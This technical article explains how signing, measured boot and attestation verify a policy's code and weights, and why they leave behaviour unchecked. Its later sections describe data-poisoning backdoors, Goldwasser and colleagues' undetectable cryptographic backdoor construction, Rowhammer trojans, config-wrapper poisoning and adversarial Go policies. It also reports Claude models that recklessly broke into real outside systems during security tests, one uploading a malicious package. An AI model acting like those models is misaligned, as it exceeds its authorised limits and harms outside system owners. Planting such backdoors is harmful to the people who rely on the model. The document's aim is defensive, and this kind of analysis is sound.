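# Verifying what a trained policy does, beyond checking the integrity of its code and weights

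## What signed code and measured boot establish

In control engineering and machine learning, a policy is a function that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Many policies are now trained neural networks. A car's cruise controller may take in the gap to the vehicle ahead and the speed at which that gap is closing, and output an acceleration. An agent, meaning a language model that acts by calling tools, takes in a task and the results of its earlier actions and outputs the next call, such as a request to read a file or load a web page. Whoever lets such a policy act needs to know that the machine is running the policy they approved and that this policy stays within acceptable limits. Computer security has mature methods for establishing what a machine is running. Methods for establishing how a network behaves are newer and more limited. They include mathematical proof, limits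 built into training, monitors that override unsafe actions, and signed records of tests.

A programmer could write the cruise controller as a rule: if the gap is shorter than two seconds of travel, brake. A reviewer can read that rule and object to it. A small neural network for the same job computes instead

`a = w₂ · σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂`

Here x holds the gap and the closing speed, a is the acceleration, and σ is a simple function that, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero. With 50 units in the middle layer, W₁, b₁, w₂ and b₂ hold a total of 201 numbers, called the weights. Training adjusts them until the outputs score well on examples or in simulation, and no person chooses any of them. No single weight means "brake when close". The program that evaluates the formula is a few lines long and stays the same whether the car brakes or speeds up, so a review of the code reveals almost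 nothing about how the car drives. The problem is worse in larger networks. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that GPT2-XL, a language model that is small by present standards, has 1.6 billion weights, which take up about 8.6 gigabytes.

### Hashes and signatures

An integrity check tests whether code or data are byte for byte what an approved party released. It relies on a cryptographic hash function, which maps data of any length to a short digest of fixed length (32 bytes for the common SHA-256). Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest, or construct an input that yields a given digest, so the digest serves as a fingerprint of the data. Changing one weight out of 1.6 billion produces a different digest.

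A digest doesn't show how large a change was or what effect it has. Rounding the last digit of one weight and replacing the whole network both produce a digest unrelated to the original. A retrained cruise controller that brakes earlier fails the check, and so does a sabotaged one.

A digest is useful only if it comes from a trustworthy source, so developers sign it. The developer hashes the file, signs the digest with a private key, and publishes the matching public key. The recipient hashes the file again and uses the public key to check the signature against the new digest. A certificate links the public key to a named person or organisation. If the private key leaks, whoever obtains it can sign any file in the developer's name. One response is Sigstore, a signing system that issues short-lived certificates and records each signature in a public log, where the supposed signer can notice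 a forgery.

### Secure boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Firmware on the motherboard loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts everything else. A corrupted early stage can give false information to every later one, so integrity checks have to begin with the first stage.

Secure Boot, a feature of the standard UEFI firmware in PCs and servers, checks each boot stage before running it and blocks any that fail. The US National Security Agency describes how this works in *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025). The firmware holds certificates that validate signatures, and it can also store the hash of a program that no certificate authority can sign. A deny list holds the certificates and hashes of programs that vendors have revoked.

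According to *Attestation Security*, the documentation of the open-source attestation tool Keylime, an attacker can reinstall an old bootloader with a known vulnerability, and it will pass the signature check because the vendor's signature is still valid. Attackers have done this in practice, and vendors have found it hard to fix because revoking a signing key can stop many legitimate machines from starting.

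In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one, records the digest, and then hands over control without blocking anything. Measured boot and Secure Boot can run side by side on one machine. The stage-by-stage chart in the NSA's *UEFI Defensive Practices Guidance* (2017) shows Secure Boot validating the bootloader and the kernel while the same start-up sequence writes hashes into numbered registers.

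Those registers sit in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component that is usually a separate chip. Software cannot write a chosen value into them. A reboot clears them, and otherwise the only permitted operation is to extend:

`new = H(old || measurement)`

H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. If the register starts at zero, and firmware, bootloader and kernel have measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, the register passes through these values:

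`r₁ = H(0 || m₁)`
`r₂ = H(r₁ || m₂)`
`r₃ = H(r₂ || m₃)`

If an intruder swaps the bootloader, the firmware hashes the substitute before running it, so the register holds a different r₂. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find a further measurement that would bring the register back to the expected r₃. A single 32-byte register thus commits to the whole sequence of measurements, including its order. The machine also keeps a readable log of every event in ordinary storage. If an intruder edits the log, it no longer reproduces the register's value.

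Keylime describes several gaps in this arrangement. The TPM does not authenticate the program that sends it a measurement, so any software on the machine can append log entries. This does little harm to the boot log, because boot events recorded after the boot has ended make no sense. It matters more for the log kept by the Linux facility that hashes files when programs access them. That log shows what a file contained when it was accessed, but the file may have changed since. The TPM also cannot ensure that the entries are true. That depends on the firmware logging accurately, and something has to check that the right firmware is running. In Keylime's example, a separate controller on the motherboard does this check. The chain always ends in a component that the user accepts without a further check, known as a root of trust.

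### The quote and the remote verifier

A record inside a machine is of little use to someone elsewhere, because compromised software could send a false copy. The TPM therefore produces a quote, which is the current register values signed with a private key that only the TPM holds. The verifier, a program on another machine, usually supplies a fresh random number for the TPM to include under the signature, so that an attacker can't replay a quote from before the break-in.

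On receiving the quote and the log, the verifier works through these steps:

1. It tests the signature with the TPM's public key, whose authenticity it can trace to a certificate from the manufacturer.
2. It runs the log entries through the extend formula and compares the result with the signed register.
3. It looks up the digests in the log in a list of reference values, the digests of components that the operator currently accepts.

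The old bootloader that passes Secure Boot fails at step 3 if the operator has removed its digest from the list, so this protection depends on the operator keeping the list up to date.

The whole procedure is called remote attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the internet standards body IETF, names the roles involved. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. In one of the document's examples, a healthcare system withholds patient records from a machine in an unknown state.

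The manufacturer's certificate shows that a TPM is genuine but not which computer it is in. The designers of the standard left this out on purpose, so operators have to link each TPM's key to its machine themselves, with an inventory or a device certificate. If they don't, an attacker may get the verifier to apply the wrong rules to a node.

Rented cloud machines pose a bigger problem because their TPM is normally software that the provider runs. No certification programme exists for virtual TPMs, and Keylime lists the provider's entire infrastructure among the things the customer must trust. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces how much the customer has to rely on the provider. It is an area of the processor whose contents the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including the provider's control software, and the processor signs a measurement of what runs inside. But most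 cloud providers still make the customer depend on some proprietary component besides the processor, and attackers with physical access have broken the protections on some of these chips.

### Carrying the chain to the weights

Measured boot covers programs. The weights are a data file that a model server reads after the kernel and the server have started, so the chain of measurements needs another step to cover them.

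*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a scheme for a vendor that keeps its weights secret but runs them behind an open-source server. The boot measurements cover the server, which then computes the digest of the weights it has loaded and binds that digest into the attestation evidence. A verifier that has never seen the weights can accept the digest because it can read the source code of the program that computed it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses the same idea inside a TEE. Its software hashes the base model together with an adapter added to it, once at start-up, and reuses the digest in every later attestation. Hashing once saves time, but *SILK* (2026) notes that data that passed the check at load can still change in memory before the processor uses them.

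Model signing supplies the reference digest that a model's own digest must match. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes the practice and distinguishes three kinds of claim that a producer can sign. The producer can claim that the model has a certain digest (an integrity claim), that a certain process produced it from certain inputs (a provenance claim), or that it has some quality, such as a benchmark score (a property claim). In each case the signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the claim is true. The group's remedy for a false claim is that customers stop trusting the signer.

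Models come as bundles of weight files, settings and tokenizers (the tables that split text into units). Signing each file separately would allow a mismatched set to pass verification. The producer therefore hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The customer checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the files on disk and accepts the model only if they all match, ideally just before loading it.

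*BadEngram* (2026), a study of attacks on memory components in language models, reports a small test of this procedure on a full production model. The verifier passed the untouched model. After the researchers installed their attack, it rejected the model and flagged exactly the six altered blocks of weights. The manifest had to cover everything because the attack left the memory table unchanged, so a check on that table alone would have missed it. According to the paper, the method cannot catch a model that was malicious when its producer signed it, a compromised signing system, or changes made after the check.

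Model signing has spread quickly. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published version 1.0 of its signing library in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the format. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, a valid signature assures the customer that nobody tampered with the files between signing and verification. It does not by itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

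### Hashing very large models

The practical obstacle is the time it takes to hash a large model. Standard hashing processes a file in sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before. It also normally runs on the CPU, while the model runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing GPT2-XL on a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. Operators who restart servers often will be tempted to skip the check.

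Their system, Sentry, moves the hashing to the GPU. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, roughly a million of them for GPT2-XL, and hashes the blocks in parallel. It then hashes the digests in pairs and repeats this until a single root digest remains, forming a Merkle tree. If one block changes, only the digests on its path to the root need recomputing, which suits models that developers keep adjusting. The root differs from the digest produced by hashing the file sequentially, so the signer and verifier must build the tree the same way. In tests, four different GPU models produced identical digests.

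The fastest version, which hashes the weights in place in GPU memory, ran 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU baseline. The top figure comes from GPT2-XL with SHA-3, which CPUs compute slowly. Modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, the usual choice in model signing. With that function, the Merkle-tree variants ran only 1.1 to 30 times as fast as the baseline on the main test card, and at best 52 times as fast on a data-centre card. The baseline also hashed sequentially on a 64-core machine. A manifest with a separate digest for each file lets a CPU hash files in parallel, which would probably close part of the gap without a GPU.

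For larger models, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) state in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that checking 100 gigabytes takes several minutes on a CPU but seconds on a GPU. Their bandwidth figures make this plausible, since moving the data to the GPU at 32 gigabytes a second takes about three seconds and the hashing can go faster than that. They also argue that hashing on the GPU closes a security gap, because an attacker with access to the connection could otherwise alter the weights after the CPU has checked them and before they reach the GPU. Their design does not yet provide hardware evidence that the GPU did the hashing, which must wait for an Intel technology that extends a TEE to attached accelerators.

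### Releasing weights only to approved software

In the arrangements described so far, a verifier learns the result of a check and then decides how to respond. A vendor that ships confidential weights to a customer's own servers wants a stronger safeguard, because the customer controls the machine. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest, a pre-1.0 open specification that makes decrypting the model conditional on the attestation result.

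The weights travel encrypted. A manifest, signed by the model's builder and a custodian, identifies the weights and lists the measurements of acceptable server software. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The server asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The processor, and the GPU if the policy requires it, then sign evidence that combines the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a temporary public key. The broker checks certificates, signatures, revocations and freshness. If all the checks pass, it encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of the matching temporary private key can open it. A server that forwards another machine's valid evidence therefore receives a key it cannot decrypt. A server that fails to renew its permission before it expires must stop serving and wipe the key.

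Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, ran the public example for the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The broker released the key when it received the approved measurement. It refused when one measurement was changed, because the new value was not on the accepted list. All 91 cases in the test suite passed. However, the example used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and the broker and server shared one ordinary Python process. Pogorelec adds that the suite skips all cryptographic checks on GPUs. The demonstration shows that the decision logic works, but it does not test whether real weights are protected on real chips. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. That would be more relevant evidence, but it is the company's own account.

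Siddique also notes that the measurement identifies the expected software but does not make it safe: "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function." Likewise, an attested policy still has any harmful behavior it learned in training.

### What a successful check supports

Suppose that every check in the chain succeeds. The verifier may then conclude the following:

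> When the verifier issued its challenge, a device with a certified key signed a record of what the machine had loaded. Every component in that record was on the verifier's list. One of those components, the model server, had computed digest d from the weights it loaded, and a named party had signed d.

Even this statement assumes that the hash function and signature scheme are unbroken, that no attacker has extracted the device's key, and that the root of trust and the approved server work as designed. It does not cover the network's outputs. For the cruise controller, it establishes that the 201 numbers are the ones the manufacturer released. If those numbers make the car speed up towards a stationary lorry, every car that passes the check will do so. A 2026 Internet-Draft by Sharif, an individual proposal with no official standing, defines a signature over model weights and likewise places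 methods for verifying behaviour outside its scope, at "a different layer".

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the car never touches the vehicle ahead. Any violation occurs within a finite run, so a recording that stops at the moment of impact proves it. The requirement that the car eventually arrives is different, because no finite recording can prove a violation when the car might still arrive later.

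A specification states precisely the limit that the policy must keep. For the cruise controller, it might require a commanded acceleration of at most −3 metres per second squared for every gap between 5 and 20 metres and every closing speed between 2 and 10 metres per second. A mathematician can try to prove that the controller with its 201 weights always keeps this limit, or find an input for which it doesn't. Whether keeping the limit is enough to prevent a collision depends on the brakes and the road, which the specification leaves out.

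The operating range is the set of inputs and conditions that a guarantee covers. For a car, this might be a dry road, speeds up to 30 metres per second and a distance sensor accurate to half a metre. If the road ices over, the car is outside that range and the guarantee no longer applies, even though the weights have not changed and every digest still matches.

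## Why a verified load leaves behaviour open

The weights are only one of the things that determine what a deployed policy does. The computation is roughly

`action = g(f(s(o); W))`

Here o is what the system observes, s prepares it for the network, f is the network with weights W, and g turns the network's output into an action. In the cruise controller, s rescales the gap and the closing speed, and g caps the acceleration at what the engine and brakes can deliver. In a language-model agent, s inserts the user's request into a prompt template, and g extracts a tool call from the model's reply. Both s and g read settings from configuration files. Chips and software libraries also round differently, so a deployed network may not compute exactly what an analyst verified. The environment then determines the action's effects and what the policy observes next.

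A digest of the weights fixes only W, though measuring more files can also fix s and g. No signature can cover the observations, because they don't exist yet when the developer signs.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. A common aim is to create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase, and then does what the attacker chose. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor signs the weights, and every later integrity check passes because the weights have not changed since they were signed.

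Language models are trained on text from across the web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make the largest models impractical to poison. In the experiments, each model was trained on an amount of text suited to its size, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. The backdoor was a harmless one that made the model produce gibberish when the prompt contained a trigger. A hundred documents did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up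 about 0.00016% of its training text.

The figure of 250 may not hold for subtler behaviour or for the largest models, because gibberish is easy to plant and 13 billion weights is small by present standards. The important finding for defenders is that adding clean data did not weaken the attack.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model when training ends as well as when it is published, because an insider could alter it in between. The earlier signature protects a clean model, but not one trained on poisoned text. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that developers also sign records of the datasets, training scripts and software behind a model, and that a gate quarantine any model whose records are missing or inadequate. They have a plan for evaluating this but no results yet, and they accept that static analysis cannot fully detect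 subtle backdoors. Such records would probably be most useful after somebody identifies a poisoned source, because developers could use them to find the models trained on it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who controls the training can do more than one who only plants documents. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on held-out data. But the company may have built in a way to get any loan approved by changing the last few digits of the requested amount, and it could sell that service to applicants.

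The paper defines such a backdoor precisely. An honest training procedure produces a classifier h that outputs +1 or −1. The malicious procedure produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take an input x and quickly compute a nearby input x′ such that

`h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)`

The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. In the black-box version, the algorithm can only submit inputs and see outputs. In the white-box version, it also receives the full description of the network, including every weight.

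The black-box construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which developers also use to sign models. The attacker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it, and adds a signature check that runs alongside the original network. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the original network's output. The altered network contains only the public key, so anyone without the private key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. Someone who can read the weights would face the same difficulty, but might notice the added check. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert.

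The bank also can't count on further training to remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves all its weights unchanged.

The white-box theorem concerns a particular training method, Random Fourier Features. It produces classifiers of the form

`h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )`

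where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of gᵢ and x. The method draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a bell-shaped distribution and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The theorem states:

If worst-case lattice problems are hard, then for every data distribution and every ε > 0, this training method has a backdoor that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect, even with complete access to the classifier. Activating the backdoor changes at most d^ε of an input's d coordinates and moves the input by at most d^ε.

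The attacker draws each gᵢ so that its inner product with the secret key is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign. For example, a term with ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ = 0.1 goes from cos(0.2π) ≈ 0.81 to cos(1.2π) ≈ −0.81. The sum of the terms therefore changes sign too, which flips the decision. Without the key, telling these vectors from honestly generated random ones means solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

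The company in this scenario runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and cheats only in its random numbers. A signed training record that lists the right data and code would therefore be accurate even though the classifier has a backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, or several servers could generate them jointly, but the company would then have to prove that it used them. Such proofs take far more work than the training alone. Tan and colleagues' proposed record includes only a hash of the random seeds, so an auditor would need to obtain the seeds and regenerate the numbers.

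The white-box result covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights stays random. Ordinary training adjusts every layer, and the paper leaves open whether the backdoor would survive that. Anyone who sees an input before and after it is altered to activate the backdoor can also recover the key by subtracting one from the other, then use it on any other input.

Poisoned data alone cannot hide a backdoor this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can teach the model their secret rule for what counts as a trigger only through the labels of the training examples. If training on those examples installs the rule, then training is a way to learn the rule from examples, so poisoning cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the training and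 recover the rule with the same accuracy.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, with two kinds of secret rule. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn. Defenders must first obtain representative examples of triggers, which access to the weights does not supply, so a customer who has never seen the trigger has nothing to learn from. The argument also doesn't apply to attackers who write the weights directly or tamper with the randomness, as Goldwasser and colleagues' attackers do.

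### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

Several results in late 2026 came close to the assumptions behind these theorems. In October, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of the new algorithm, for n variables, as about

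`2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))`

for some constant C, leaving out a polynomial factor. That is less than the hypothesis required but far more than any polynomial. The backdoor theorems only require that polynomial-time attackers fail, so the existence of one-way functions remains a reasonable assumption.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected schemes, but said they do not include the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The black-box backdoor is largely unaffected because it works with essentially any signature scheme, so an attacker can pick a sound one. The risk to model signing is greater, because if the weaknesses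 extend to a scheme that developers use to sign weights, an attacker might be able to forge a signature that every verifier accepts. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

The white-box theorem depends on lattices. In November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that attacks certain lattice problems much faster than earlier methods as the problems grow. It exploits structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity makes cryptography more efficient. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the speed-up appears only when the structure is far larger than in deployed schemes, so the algorithm breaks none of them. The theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have such structure. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG,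 2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum or classical attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and that some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them.

A more direct threat had come in August, when Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) records in an update that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry showed within the month that the algorithm cannot work, so the assumption behind the white-box theorem stands.

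A variant for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, rests on a different conjecture, that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a large group of mutually linked points hidden in a random graph. The lattice results do not affect this conjecture. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't either, because researchers already knew much faster methods for finding the hidden group, and those methods still do not run in polynomial time.

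### What proofs and monitors can do about a backdoor

The white-box theorem limits mathematical proof as well as testing. Suppose a sound polynomial-time verifier could prove, for a good share of honestly trained networks of this type, that no small change to a given input flips the decision. A sound verifier never proves a false statement, so it would never prove this for a backdoored network. Running it would therefore distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. So any sound polynomial-time verifier must fail to prove this for nearly all honest networks too, at least for changes as large as those that trigger the backdoor.

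Proof is still useful. The argument requires inputs with many coordinates, because the secret must be hidden among them, and the cruise controller's two inputs are too few to hide one. If a sound verifier proves that the controller brakes for every gap and closing speed in a stated range, then no backdoor can stop it from braking within that range, whoever trained it.

A second option, analysed by Goldwasser and colleagues, is to run the classifier on many slightly altered copies of the input and average the results. This neutralises any backdoor whose trigger changes the input much less than the alterations do. But an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and making the alterations larger reduces the classifier's accuracy.

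A monitor can limit the losses from a backdoor without finding it. The bank could require a person to approve every loan above a certain amount, which would cap the loss from each fraudulent application. This rule would not help with small loans that look ordinary.

### Parts that the signature leaves out

Suppose the cruise controller's software divides the measured gap by 50 before passing it to the network, and reads the 50 from a settings file. If somebody changes the number to 25, a gap of 20 metres reaches the network as if it were 40, and the car brakes late. The weights and their digest are unchanged. A proof about the network remains correct, but the network's inputs no longer represent the actual gap.

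Language models have more such parts. A prompt template formats each request, and a system prompt gives the model standing instructions. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model, and the two often come from different developers. If only the base model is signed, the combined policy is in effect unsigned.

In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied wrappers (scripts that build prompts and process answers) and the configuration files they read. In their scenario, a malicious developer republishes a genuine model with an altered wrapper and configuration file. The hidden behaviour activates only when the two match, so it is harder to spot by inspecting the files separately. The wrapper then changes the answer the model has produced. The researchers tested the attack on fifteen deployments of language and vision-language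 models, including some closed models available only over the internet.

It is not surprising that a program can rewrite text passing through it. The attack also requires a secret key in the victim's running environment, so the attacker needs some influence over the deployment. The study matters because, as Arif and colleagues note, existing safeguards concentrate on weights, packages and containers and rarely cover templates and configuration files.

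The natural remedy is to extend the signed manifest to adapters and templates as well. The manifest should also rule out any file it does not list, because an extra file can do harm without altering the listed ones. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that model hubs could reject bundles containing unlisted components. The Coalition also allows customers to check only the components they use, which saves time but is safe only if they know exactly what their server will load.

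An operator who adjusts the system prompt every day must approve a new reference value every day, and people who approve changes that often may stop reading them. An agent that reads web pages also takes in text that has no reference value, because nobody could have listed it in advance, and some of that text may contain instructions.

A monitor with its own connection to the sensor is a second safeguard. In the cruise-control example, it would measure the true gap of 20 metres and could brake regardless of the settings file.

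### Weights that change in memory

Weights that passed the check at load can still change in memory, through a chance fault or an attack known as Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in densely packed rows, and repeatedly accessing one row can flip bits in neighbouring rows. The attacker never writes to the victim's memory, so ordinary access controls do not stop the attack.

In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar demonstrated Rowhammer on a graphics processor. They produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000 and used them against image-recognition networks whose weights were stored in the same memory. In the worst case, a single flip cut accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

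One bit can do this because of how computers store fractions. In the common 16-bit format, five bits hold an exponent, which sets the scale of the number. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 multiplies it by 65,536, giving 32,768. A weight that large can swamp the contributions of all the other weights.

Bit flips can also change a network's behaviour without the sudden, widespread failure that would make them easy to notice. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), Li, Meng and colleagues installed a backdoor by flipping one carefully chosen bit. The backdoor responded to its trigger more than 99% of the time on average, while accuracy on normal inputs barely changed. The attacker in that study knows the network's weights, which is realistic for openly published models.

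Both attacks also require the attacker to run a program on the victim's hardware, so they are mainly a concern for shared machines, such as rented cloud servers. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flip, blocked the flips in the GPU study. Turning it on slowed the tested card by up to 10% on machine-learning work.

The other defence is to repeat the measurement, and hashing on the GPU is fast enough for an operator to do this every few minutes. An altered network could still act between two checks. A proof about the approved weights does not help then, because the machine is no longer running them. For a car or a robot arm, a monitor that checks each action before it takes effect covers the interval, unless the same fault has corrupted the monitor.

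### Sound weights and rare inputs

A policy can also fail when nobody has tampered with it. KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and kept the tactics that worked. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

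The winning program is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it easily. It beats KataGo by steering the game into an otherwise rare position in which KataGo's stones form a large ring. KataGo doesn't detect the threat to capture the ring until it is too late to save it. One of the researchers learned the method and beat strong Go programs without a computer's help. Every move was legal, and KataGo's weights were unmodified from its developers' release.

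Attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added positions from the attack to its training. For the second, the researchers repeatedly trained a new attacker and then retrained KataGo against it. For the third, they built a Go program on a different network design, the vision transformer. Some of the defended programs held up against known attacks, but newly trained attackers won most of their games against every defended program.

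Unlike planted backdoors, weaknesses like this are ones anyone can look for. They also tend to need larger changes to the input than backdoors do. Goldwasser and colleagues cite results showing that a random input with d coordinates is usually within about √d of a point where the decision changes, whereas their backdoor needs a change of only about d^ε. With 10,000 coordinates and ε = 0.1, those distances are 100 and about 2.5, ignoring constants.

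Measuring more of the system cannot help, because nothing is wrong with the files. Proof would be the ideal remedy, since it covers rare inputs as well as common ones, and it is feasible for a small controller. For Go, it would require defining a blunder precisely and then proving that the policy never makes one across an astronomical number of positions. A monitor could catch the known attack by using the rules of Go to look for rings in danger of capture, but it would miss a new attack that exploits a different kind of position.

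### Authorised models that exceed their limits

AI companies give their models practice targets to test how well the models can attack computer systems. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests, and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, from which other people's software could have fetched it.

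The configuration error explains how the models could reach real systems but not why they continued. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

An integrity check on the model would have passed in each of these tests, because the approved model was running. The testers had asked it to break into computers and intended it to attack only the practice targets, but neither the weights nor the server software enforced that limit.

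Measurement could have caught half of the problem, the open network connection, if the testers had recorded the intended network settings as a reference value and compared the actual settings with it before the test. Proof would have helped little, because nobody knows how to express "this computer belongs to someone else" as a condition on a language model's inputs. The most direct safeguard is a monitor outside the model, in this case a firewall that permits connections only to the practice targets' addresses. It would have stopped the break-ins whether or not the model classified its surroundings correctly.

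Such a monitor can only enforce limits that someone has been able to express as rules. For example, a firewall can block an agent from reaching strangers' servers. But if the agent's job includes writing to customers, the firewall must let those messages through, and it cannot distinguish truthful messages from false ones.

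## Proving limits on a network's outputs

Some limits are easy to state as conditions on numbers, and a computer can sometimes prove that a network keeps them. Such a proof starts from a region R of possible inputs and a condition P on the outputs. It shows that

`for every input x in R, the output f(x) satisfies P`

where f is the network with its weights fixed. If the statement is false, R contains at least one counterexample, an input whose output breaks P. A verifier is a program that looks for a proof or a counterexample. The statement covers a single pass from input to output. Whether an aircraft stays safe while a network steers it for a minute is a harder question, because each output then changes the next input.

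### The ACAS Xu networks

Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as an example. A prototype of the system uses 45 small networks to give advice on turning. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and the others for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

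One required property covers encounters in which another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. R is a five-dimensional box covering a range of distances and speeds, a narrow range of directions, and headings close to head-on. P requires that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Even if a tester simulated a million such encounters and found no violation, the other points in the box would remain unchecked.

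Each network has 300 ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Once the sign of each unit's input is fixed, the whole network becomes a linear function, and standard algorithms can find its largest value over a box of inputs. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

### How Reluplex searched for counterexamples

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that avoids most of these combinations. A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how it works:

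`y = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂)`, with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1

Suppose the claim is that y always stays below 2.5. The solver looks for a counterexample, so it assumes that y is at least 2.5 and searches for values that fit. It gives each unit two variables, b for the input and f for the output:

`b₁ = x₁ + x₂`, `b₂ = x₁ − x₂`, `y = f₁ + f₂`

The solver handles these linear equations with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. At first it does not enforce the ReLU conditions f₁ = relu(b₁) and f₂ = relu(b₂), so it may start with x₁ = x₂ = 0, f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 0.5. These values satisfy the linear equations, although both units should output 0.

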